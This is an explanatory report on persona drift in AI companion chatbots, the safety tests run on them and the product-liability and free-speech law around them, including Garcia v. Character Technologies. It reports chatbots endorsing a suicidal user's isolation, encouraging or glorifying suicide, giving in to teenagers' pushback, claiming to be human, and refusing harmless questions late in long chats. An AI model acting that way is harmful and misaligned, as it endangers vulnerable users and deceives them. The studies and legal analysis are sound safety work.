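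In the most worrying example, Llama talked with a simulated user in distress. At first it described itself as there to provide assistance, but as the user grew attached, it claimed never to have interacted with anyone like them. The user stopped wanting to talk to anybody else and finally spoke of leaving the world behind, which Llama endorsed. In a similar conversation, Qwen promised a withdrawn user that it would be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

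The researchers then tried to prevent this with activation capping, which stops the model's position on the axis from falling below a floor. At each chosen layer, the software changes the activations $h$ by the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0),$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position on the axis (with $v$ scaled to length one) and $\tau$ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2 in the assistant's direction. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The best settings applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

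Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to obtain harmful answers. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama stayed friendly but suggested contact with other people, and it treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

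The 60% figure comes from deliberate attempts to misuse the model. For vulnerable users, the evidence is a few replayed conversations in which the simulated user's messages stayed the same whatever the model answered. None of the four performance tests measured how well a model plays a character, and holding a model close to its assistant role might make it worse at playing Bram, the lighthouse keeper. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so an operator that rents its model usually couldn't apply it.

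### Drifting back to the assistant

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and inserted test questions there, so they could compare answers to the same question early and late in the conversation.

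As the conversations went on, the characters' knowledge and style became less faithful, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model with no persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character from the model with no persona had fallen by 41%. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. The conversations all fitted within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to the character descriptions.

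Models refused more unsafe requests as their personas faded. At the start, models with a persona complied with more of these requests than models without one, but later their refusal rate approached that of the plain models. In the interviews, they also began to refuse more harmless questions. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

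The two studies started from different points, but their findings agree. Lu and her colleagues began with the assistant, and emotional conversation moved the model away from it. Luz de Araujo and his colleagues began with a character, and the model slid back towards the assistant. In both studies, the model was safer as the assistant. Requests for practical help made characters fade faster, and they also kept models near the assistant end of Lu's axis. In one of Lu's examples, Qwen was playing an unethical information broker and returned to the assistant's range after enough ordinary explanations. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

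Both processes operate at once in Bram's conversation with his user. His description may lose its influence on the model, which would bring the model back towards the assistant, while what she confides pushes it further away. Neither study tested the two processes together, so the findings don't show which effect would be stronger.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a character fades. Four models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations, each with 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. Judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the character's distinctive behaviour disappeared within 14 replies.

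A two-sentence reminder slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and resending the whole persona slowed it by 35% to 38%. The most effective method slowed it by 87%, using a second model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the early part of the conversation and write a short correction for whatever had changed. No method stopped the decline completely. Sending reminders only after drift appeared worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

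An operator might use similar corrections to keep a safety rule in force, though this study tested only how well a model stayed in character. The operator would have to decide which behaviour to restore, because repeating Bram's full description would also renew his suspicion of everyone on the mainland.

A model's long conversations may also settle into a characteristic pattern. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), copies of the same model debated each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. The debates began alike, but each model's replies gradually settled into a pattern of their own, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when the copies had no sides to defend. When different models debated, some influenced their partners much more than others did. Claude Haiku had a strong influence, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

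This makes the return to a default in *Persistent Personas?* less surprising, but a conversation can also settle into a state that isn't sensible. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier report from Anthropic in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. A person can change the subject, feel hurt or log off, so these exchanges between models provide little evidence of where a conversation with a human user would settle.

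### Why the behaviour changes

One proposed cause is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Suppose Bram's description is 500 tokens long. After 1,500 tokens of conversation it makes up a quarter of what the model reads, and after 49,500 tokens it makes up 1%. Models don't give every token equal weight, but the description still competes with a growing amount of other text. Luz de Araujo and colleagues consider this dilution a plausible explanation for their results but did not test it directly. If the explanation is right, the operator's instructions should weaken as well as the student's. For example, the rule that Bram must step out of character in an emergency would weaken along with his gruffness.

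A tendency to agree with the user is another likely cause. Leins and colleagues cite research showing that training rewards socially expected answers and that models can become more agreeable as a conversation gets longer. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 general chatbots. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, so any average difference between the copies came from the teenager's reply.

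When the teenager pushed back, chatbots became more likely to give in. Failures rose by 11.8 percentage points on mental health diagnosis, 11.9 on help with substance misuse and 9.7 on advice about medication. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points, with increases in 17 of the 18 chatbots. A system prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to put safety first cut that increase to 1.6 points.

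Some chatbots save the reasoning they produce before a reply, which partly shows how this happens. In 6% of the cases Mock and colleagues examined, the reasoning noted a risk but skipped or postponed a necessary step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused it. The automatic judge marked 68% of those replies as failures. Respecting a refusal is usually good manners, but a teenager in danger may refuse help several times before accepting it.

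Memory can make a character's behaviour safer or riskier. If a conversation outgrows the context window, the model may lose an early mention of despair. A stored note that the user trusts Bram more than her sister could bring that intimacy into every new chat. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry warning signs forward too. The drift studies tested single conversations without stored notes, so they can't show how much memory adds to drift over weeks.

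The last cause is a conflict in the product's design. Bram is supposed to stay in character through sad stories but break character as soon as the user is really sad. *Persistent Personas?* found that models playing characters were generally worse at following instructions than the same models without a character, and an order to break character is an instruction. The models Lu tested also moved away from the assistant role when users disclosed their emotions. The messages that call for the most caution from the assistant may therefore be the most likely to weaken that caution.

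### What OpenAI has changed

A week after its August 2025 statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By late September it was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In principle this addresses drift, because a different model handles the sensitive messages, but the system still has to recognise them.

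In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations, which it did not publish. When it introduced safety summaries in May 2026, OpenAI checked whether they made ordinary chats worse and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred.

OpenAI's newer tests are better suited to measuring drift because a simulated user reacts to each reply, and a grader checks every message from the model, not just the last. The results in *GPT-5.6* (2026) show that progress can reverse. On self-harm, the share of acceptable messages rose from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant. It then fell to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in August, so the share of messages that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

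OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. As with the company's earlier tests, the 9.9% is not a rate for ordinary use. Still, a character can become less safe overnight when its underlying model changes, even if nobody has edited its description. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

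### Tests with simulated teenagers and people in crisis

Mock and colleagues, at the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, built the most detailed of the recent tests with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. GPT-5.6 Terra played users aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. Without any added prompt, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, with failure rates ranging from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

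The prompt about the user's age reduced the overall failure rate to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, the measure closest to the line about the boats coming back in spring, stayed at 52%. Prompting is apparently better at getting a model to avoid something than at getting it to notice a hint.

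These rates are high partly because the researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The automatic judge's ratings of whether replies were adequate also matched clinicians' ratings only moderately. Twenty exchanges is a short conversation for a companion chatbot, since someone who writes 30 messages a night would pass that point on the first evening.

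The 18 chatbots were general assistants. The strongest evidence on companion apps comes from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers tested products through their public interfaces between May and July 2026, so the results reflect any prompts and filters the companies had in place. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half.

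GPT-5.4 checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs or replacing professional care. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
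| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters used the same default model, and the therapist did worse than the bully, so a reassuring job title evidently gave users no protection. With the teenagers who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful instances per conversation, against 4.2 for the general chatbots. Companion apps could respond warmly, but they rarely referred anyone to crisis help (5.4%, against 82.9% for the general chatbots).

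Grok had one of the highest rates of harm even though it fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations. Its rate of harm rose from 65% when the user had suicidal thoughts to 100% when the user had a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. In 70.8% of the companion apps' conversations with users who had a plan, at least one reply glorified suicide, encouraged it or gave harmful information.

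Six experts reviewed the study's definitions of harmful behaviour, but they did not check the judge's ratings of the conversations. The only judge was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured OpenAI's product, although it rated Anthropic's even safer. Liao and colleagues also note that the judge may simply have reacted more strongly to explicit talk of a plan. The two stages were separate conversations, so the rise in harm between them doesn't measure drift. The companion apps were already producing harmful replies within the first 20 turns with users who had no plan.

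## Whether an AI character is a product, and what makes it defective

Test results like these can help a plaintiff show that a companion app is dangerous. Whether the plaintiff must also show that the company was careless depends on whether the app counts as a product. Strict liability applies to products, so someone who falls from a collapsing ladder can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Courts generally judge a service by whether the provider took reasonable care, so a patient harmed by a doctor's bad advice has to prove that the doctor was careless. Courts rarely hold anyone liable for the effect of an idea, so a reader who becomes depressed after reading a novel normally has no claim against the publisher.

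Bram Okker, an AI character, is like a ladder because he is software that a company designed and distributed. He is like a doctor because he answers his user night after night, as a counsellor might, and like a novel because he affects her only through words.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American decision on whether such an app is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia filed the suit in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. In ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, Judge Anne Conway summarised Garcia's allegations, which she had to treat as true at that stage.

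Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked to a teacher character and a therapist character, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left the basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media for his troubles. His last messages were to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote of coming home to her, and the replies encouraged him to come.

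Some of Garcia's complaints concerned what the characters had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app, which did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting tools, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The company had also given its characters human mannerisms. They stuttered and wrote "uhm", and an ellipsis appeared before each reply as if someone were typing.

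Character Technologies argued that all this was a service rather than a product. Florida law gave Judge Conway little guidance. It follows the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, which lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products but doesn't define the word. A later edition defines products as tangible goods, plus things such as electricity that people distribute and use in a similar way. In new kinds of cases, Florida's Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what courts elsewhere have done.

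Courts elsewhere had mostly refused to treat words and ideas as products. One rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing, and another rejected a claim about *Dungeons & Dragons*. But courts also distinguish an idea from the thing that carries it. In 2022 a Florida trial court considered a claim that the Lyft app had distracted a Lyft driver who hit the plaintiff. It called the app a product because the plaintiff was complaining about the app itself, not about any idea in it.

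Judge Conway drew the same line in May 2025. She found that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that although the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

Judge Conway let the negligence claim go ahead too, although Florida law normally imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide without custody or control of that person. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. The judge relied instead on a broader rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it if they can control the risk. Garcia's case therefore didn't depend entirely on the product classification. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the characters' output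 as protected speech.

Garcia's lawyers read the product ruling broadly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the language model itself is a product. The order is narrower, because Judge Conway's wording excludes claims about the ideas in the model's sentences. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), a law firm's summary, includes this limit. The limit matters because a model's whole function is to produce sentences, so if the model were the product in every respect, lawyers could describe almost any harmful sentence as a malfunction.

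The ruling is also only one federal trial judge's view of Florida law. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) notes that the defendants sought permission for an immediate appeal, which the judge refused in July 2025. No higher court reviewed her reasoning before the parties settled.

The parties in Garcia's case told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Character Technologies and Google also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a timeline of the case, shows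 a law firm still claiming a share of the pending settlement in February. In a related Colorado case, the parties were still finalising their settlement in April. The final dismissal with prejudice reportedly came in October 2026, and no jury ever decided whether Character.AI was defective.

### Where the app ends and the words begin

Lyft's app could distract a driver whatever words were on the screen, but an AI character's faults are much harder to separate from its words. In the *Garcia* order, Judge Conway counted human mannerisms among the design choices, even though a stutter or an "uhm" is part of a reply's text. The best explanation is probably that the company gave such habits to characters of every kind, whatever the topic.

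Suppose Bram's user writes that she is tired of everything, and Bram answers that the sea takes us all in the end and only fools row against it. In a novel, that line would plainly be expression. To bring a product claim, her lawyers would need to identify a design decision by the company that contributed to it. They might find that the operator had trained the model to prolong conversations and that bleak intimacy did so, or that the app ran no crisis check on companion chats.

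Or they might find that the student had written "Bram thinks hope is for fools" in the description. The despair would then have started as the student's own expression, which would give the operator a better defence. But the operator still chose to let a stranger's description govern a reply to someone who might be suicidal.

An expert witness could test some of these explanations by rerunning Bram's replies with most of the persona removed, as Zhang and colleagues did with their story characters' choices. If the model still produced hopeless replies without the student's description, the student would be a less convincing cause. The expert would have to run each version many times, because the same input can lead to different replies.

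Another way to sort the claims is by what a repair would involve. The company could check ages, add a reporting button or limit the length of a session without changing Bram's outlook, so complaints about those omissions look like complaints about design. If the only repair is to stop every character from expressing despair, the plaintiff is objecting to an idea. No court has adopted this as a formal test, but it fits the decisions that Judge Conway relied on. In one of them, a case against the dating app Grindr, the plaintiff objected to the lack of age detection and to an interface that displayed the nearest users first, not to what users wrote to one another. That decision is weak authority, however, because it was only a recommendation, and the parties ended the case before the court could adopt it.

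A skilled lawyer can get round the repair test by recasting an objection to a sentence as an objection to the missing filter that would have caught it. For example, "the app let a character express despair" can become "the app lacked a despair filter". If courts accepted every such claim, the exception for ideas would disappear, but if they rejected them all, a company could avoid product liability for almost anything its characters write. Courts could take a workable middle position by looking at what triggers the safeguard. A system that reacts when a user seems to be in danger depends on that user's condition, so it can leave Bram as gloomy as the student wanted him for everyone else.

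Sewell's last exchange shows why it matters what triggers a filter. A fictional queen asking her lover to come home is ordinary romance, and a filter that banned the phrase would ruin many harmless stories. Garcia alleged that characters had also made remarks to him about suicide. Her design argument is stronger if the app could have connected those remarks to the last exchange than if she had to rely on the last reply alone, because the danger lay in what "home" might mean to Sewell.

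### How courts judge a design

If a court accepts that an app is a product, the plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and American courts use two main tests for defective designs. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many states that use the second test require the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger without costing too much or making the product much less useful.

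States use different tests. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test and held that plaintiffs need not prove an alternative design, though they may offer evidence of one. California allows either test, but its courts reserve the consumer-expectations test for dangers that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Under the risk-benefit test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden to the manufacturer, which must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

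That restriction could keep many chatbot cases out of the test, because few people know how a companion chatbot should behave after 900 messages, and a jury might need experts to explain what was possible. Companies can also argue that, as more people read about deaths after chatbot conversations, ordinary users come to expect some danger. A widely reported fault could then become harder to call a defect even though nobody has fixed it.

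In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, someone who never read a product's warning, or who already knew of the danger, cannot win such a claim. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for more help if she had known of its dangers. The defendants objected that she hadn't described any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his devices, but Judge Conway found no rule requiring her to do so in a complaint.

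The content of the warning would also matter in Bram's case. A line under the chat box stating that characters are fictional covers something the user probably knows, but omits the risks that Bram may agree with her worst suspicions about her family and that people sometimes become dependent on companions. If the user is a child, a warning that only the child sees may do little for the parent who could act on it.

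John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, opposes any strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the injury but cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences, and that companies may hold back systems whose benefits are large but less visible. His objection is strongest against the consumer-expectations test, under which a jury can find a defect without considering the product's benefits. It is weaker against the risk-utility test, because the company can present those benefits in its defence. That test and negligence both depend on much the same question, whether a reasonable design would have been safer. A plaintiff who has to prove a reasonable alternative design therefore gains less from having the AI character classed as a product than the term "strict liability" suggests.

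### Flattery, human-like claims and conversations that don't end

The consumer-expectations test is hard to apply to flattery because people expect a companion to be nice. Bram's user may want him to admire her drawings. If she says her sister is plotting against her, she has less reason to expect that he will agree merely because training rewarded agreement. A jury could regard the praise as the product working properly and the agreement as a hidden danger, though both may come from the same tendency in the model.

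Her lawyers would have stronger arguments under the risk-utility test. When OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, an earlier version that flattered users less already existed, so the company could hardly have called that alternative impractical. The safety prompt that Mock and colleagues tested, which reduced failures on emotional dependence, would also be cheap to add. An operator could still reply that users come to Bram for warmth, and that a companion that argues with them about their families would drive many of them away. The jury would have to decide how much warmth a safer version would lose.

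Flattery is also easier to treat as a design feature than a single gloomy line is, because a tendency to agree affects replies on every subject and favours no opinion except the user's own. But since it is only a tendency, a plaintiff would have to connect it to the replies that did the damage, and a less agreeable model might have given some of the same replies.

Characters that claim to be human raise a different problem, because a company's own advertising helps shape what users expect. Character.AI marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive", according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. A company that advertises lifelike characters can't easily argue that every user, especially a 14-year-old, should have known they weren't real people.

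The developer does have an argument about fiction, since anyone who starts a chat with a dragon queen or a lighthouse keeper from the 1890s has some reason to know that the speaker is invented. If a user asks Bram during a story whether he is made of flesh and blood, "aye, and cold flesh it is" is a good answer. The same answer becomes dangerous if she has stopped playing and sincerely wants to know. An alternative design could keep the story going but answer a sincere question plainly, or show a notice outside the chat that Bram is software. The notice would barely disrupt immersion because Bram doesn't have to break character. Telling a sincere question from a playful one is harder, and the model would sometimes get it wrong.

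This defence is weaker for therapist characters, because a claim to hold a licence is useful mainly if the user believes it. But Judge Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed his therapist characters held real licences. A plaintiff has to show that the false impression affected the person who was hurt, not just that it could have misled somebody.

An app's failure to end a crisis conversation automatically is easier to describe as a design defect. The operator decides whether the app can stop, pause or hand over a conversation, whatever Bram's outlook on life. Better detection alone wouldn't cure the defect, since Grok usually recognised the crisis in the Singapore tests and still gave harmful replies. A user who tells an app that she has a suicide plan might reasonably expect it to interrupt the story.

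But ending the chat may not be the best alternative design. It could leave a desperate person alone at the worst moment and teach her not to mention suicide next time. It would also interrupt many people who were in no danger, about ten for each real crisis at the error rates in the earlier invented example. A plaintiff would probably do better to propose a milder design, in which the app responds to a flag from the classifier by dropping Bram's persona, showing a crisis number and letting the user keep talking to the plain assistant. A false alarm would then only briefly break the user's immersion.

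Companies have since adopted some of these measures. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI added pop-ups pointing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from holding back-and-forth conversations with characters. Such changes suggest that a safer design was feasible, but a jury may not be allowed to treat them as proof of a defect. Federal courts generally exclude later safety improvements as proof of a defect so that companies aren't afraid to make them. They admit them mainly when a company disputes that the improvement was possible. California's Supreme Court declined in 1974 to apply the state's similar rule to strict liability, so whether an AI character counts as a product can also affect what evidence the jury hears.

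### The same faults as negligence

Before *Garcia*, California judge Carolyn Kuhl had reached the opposite conclusion about social media platforms. Children and parents had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over addiction, depression, eating disorders and self-harm. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Kuhl held that the platforms are not "products" for product liability. She dismissed the strict liability claims but allowed the plaintiffs to sue for negligence, and to sue Meta for fraudulent concealment.

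The plaintiffs wrote their 300-page complaint to meet both defect tests. They alleged that parents did not expect the apps to be addictive, and that the companies could have used safer designs, including robust age verification, parental controls and default limits on the length and frequency of sessions. Although the apps were not treated as products, the same facts could still be used under negligence to show what a reasonable company would have done.

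It also did not remove the problem of separating design from content. Judge Kuhl said it was critical to her decision that the plaintiffs had blamed design features for their injuries. But they blamed eating disorders on design in some passages and on other people's posts in others. Their objection to Snapchat's "streaks", which reward friends for contacting each other every day, did concern design. A streak works the same way whatever the friends send, so it is closer to a companion's nightly notification than to anything Bram writes.

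Courts remain divided on the "product" label. A federal court in California also heard social media cases in 2023 and compared particular functions of the platforms to tangible goods, which let product claims over those functions proceed. It considered each function separately, as Judge Conway later did in part, while Judge Kuhl ruled on the platforms as a whole. Considering functions separately seems better for AI characters, because one label can't describe an app that contains a faulty age check, a useful service and a great deal of fiction.

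In March 2026, a jury in the Los Angeles cases found Meta and Google liable for harm to a woman known in court papers as K.G.M., who had used social media as a child (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Consumer Rights in India*). Her lawyers argued that recommendations, autoplay and likes had fuelled an addiction that damaged her mental health. Both companies were expected to appeal. Kumar and colleagues see the verdict as a useful framework for design-defect claims about AI, but it fits those claims more loosely than they suggest. It shows that a jury can blame a platform's design for psychological harm, but it does not establish that an app is a product, because Judge Kuhl had removed strict product liability from the coordinated cases in 2023.

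It also concerned features that a company can describe without quoting a single post. Autoplay, for example, works the same way with cookery videos as with distressing ones. The nearest equivalents in a companion app are notifications, streaks and paid upgrades, and lawyers could adapt the K.G.M. arguments to them quite directly. The arguments are harder to apply to guilt appeals made when a user tries to leave, because that feature consists of sentences. But the companion's operator can't blame those sentences on another user's post, since they come from a system that the operator chose and configured.

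K.G.M. is weak evidence of how juries in general treat such claims, because most of the later cases known so far ended before a jury could decide them. California has had more than 3,300 similar suits, according to the Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial* (2026), and courts pick a few "bellwether" cases to show how the whole group might turn out. One of the bellwether plaintiffs, a 15-year-old girl, withdrew in August because she wanted to move on with her life, her lawyer said. Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026) reports that a month earlier, a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* describes another settlement, during jury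 selection for the second Los Angeles trial, that left Snap as the only defendant.

### Laws that cover software or services expressly

Legislatures can settle in advance whether product liability covers AI characters. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 extends product liability to services as well as goods, and Kumar and colleagues think its wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But the Act excludes free services, which could rule out many companion apps. It also covers emotional distress only when the distress accompanies a physical injury, an illness or damage to property. Kumar and colleagues know of no consumer case about AI in the Indian courts, so their reading remains untested.

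The European Union has gone further with its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies whether the software runs on the user's phone or on a distant server, so Bram's operator could not avoid it by calling the app a cloud service. A free app also counts if the company supplies it as part of its business.

Under the directive's single test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product, how it may change by learning after its release, and the particular needs of its intended users, so a companion aimed at teenagers would have to be safe for them. The standard depends on what the public may rightly demand, not on what any one user assumes, which should also prevent a company from benefiting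 when users grow used to a dangerous product.

Plaintiffs also get help with proof. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the plaintiff suffered. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the plaintiff shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A plaintiff who has the chat log but no access to the model may benefit more from the right to evidence than from having the AI character classed as a product.

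The directive allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health, such as a depressive illness that needs treatment. Loneliness, a ruined friendship or grief over a deleted companion would not qualify on its own. If Bram's user became clinically depressed, she could have a claim without any physical injury, a stronger position than she would have in much of the United States.

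The directive's recitals state that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the older law, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that mistaken advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. A company could argue that Bram's advice about the sister is information of the same kind. Her lawyers could answer that the product is the program, which, unlike a newspaper, generates its advice from what the user has just confided. No court has yet applied the new directive to such a case.

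Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The cutoff is harder to apply to chatbots because companies change them constantly. According to the recitals, software that an update substantially modifies counts as newly available from the time of the update, so replacing the model behind Bram in 2027 could bring an old app under the new rules. If a state misses the deadline, a user generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, but national judges would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

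## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

Two defences can end an American lawsuit before either side has handed over a document, even if the plaintiff has a strong case that the app is defective. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for speech, and Section 230, a federal law of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. The defences are hard to combine, because the more a company describes Bram's replies as its own expression, the harder it becomes to argue that somebody else provided them.

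### The precedents on films, songs and games

The First Amendment restrains the government, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that it also limits the damages a court can award in a private suit over words. Character Technologies relied on that principle when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

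Its lawyers compared the app's characters to those in video games. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that games get the same protection as books because they also communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. California had argued that games are different because the player takes part. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that children had been choosing how the plot unfolds in adventure books since 1969. This kind of expression loses its protection only if it falls into a few narrow categories, such as defamation or incitement to imminent lawless action.

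The lawyers also cited a long line of failed lawsuits, including ones that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on *Dungeons & Dragons*, according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). "The medium makes no difference," one lawyer wrote. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, took the company's side and gave more examples in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In 1979 a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that a broadcaster should have protected a boy from an "addiction" to violent television. In 1997 a federal court in Texas refused to make a record company police its recordings, because only the blandest music would remain on sale.

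These precedents are persuasive about self-censorship, but they concern works that are the same for everyone. A broadcaster can't see that one viewer is in despair, so it could protect her only by changing the programme for everyone. Bram's operator has his user's messages and could treat her differently without changing anyone else's story. Media companies have also not won every such case. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose live contest sent teenagers racing after a disc jockey and led to a fatal crash. The station had acted only through words, but the court saw no constitutional objection to holding it liable.

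Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive what the characters wrote, rather than claiming its own right to speak. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, discusses this approach in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He sees an advantage in it, because a company that avoids saying who publishes the words can still deny being the publisher if sued for defamation. But he is extremely uncomfortable with celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted and had come to harm.

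### What Judge Conway decided

Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, according to an Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's website. This didn't help the company, because she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the characters' output was speech. In her view, the company's lawyers had compared the app with other media without explaining how it resembles them, and had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

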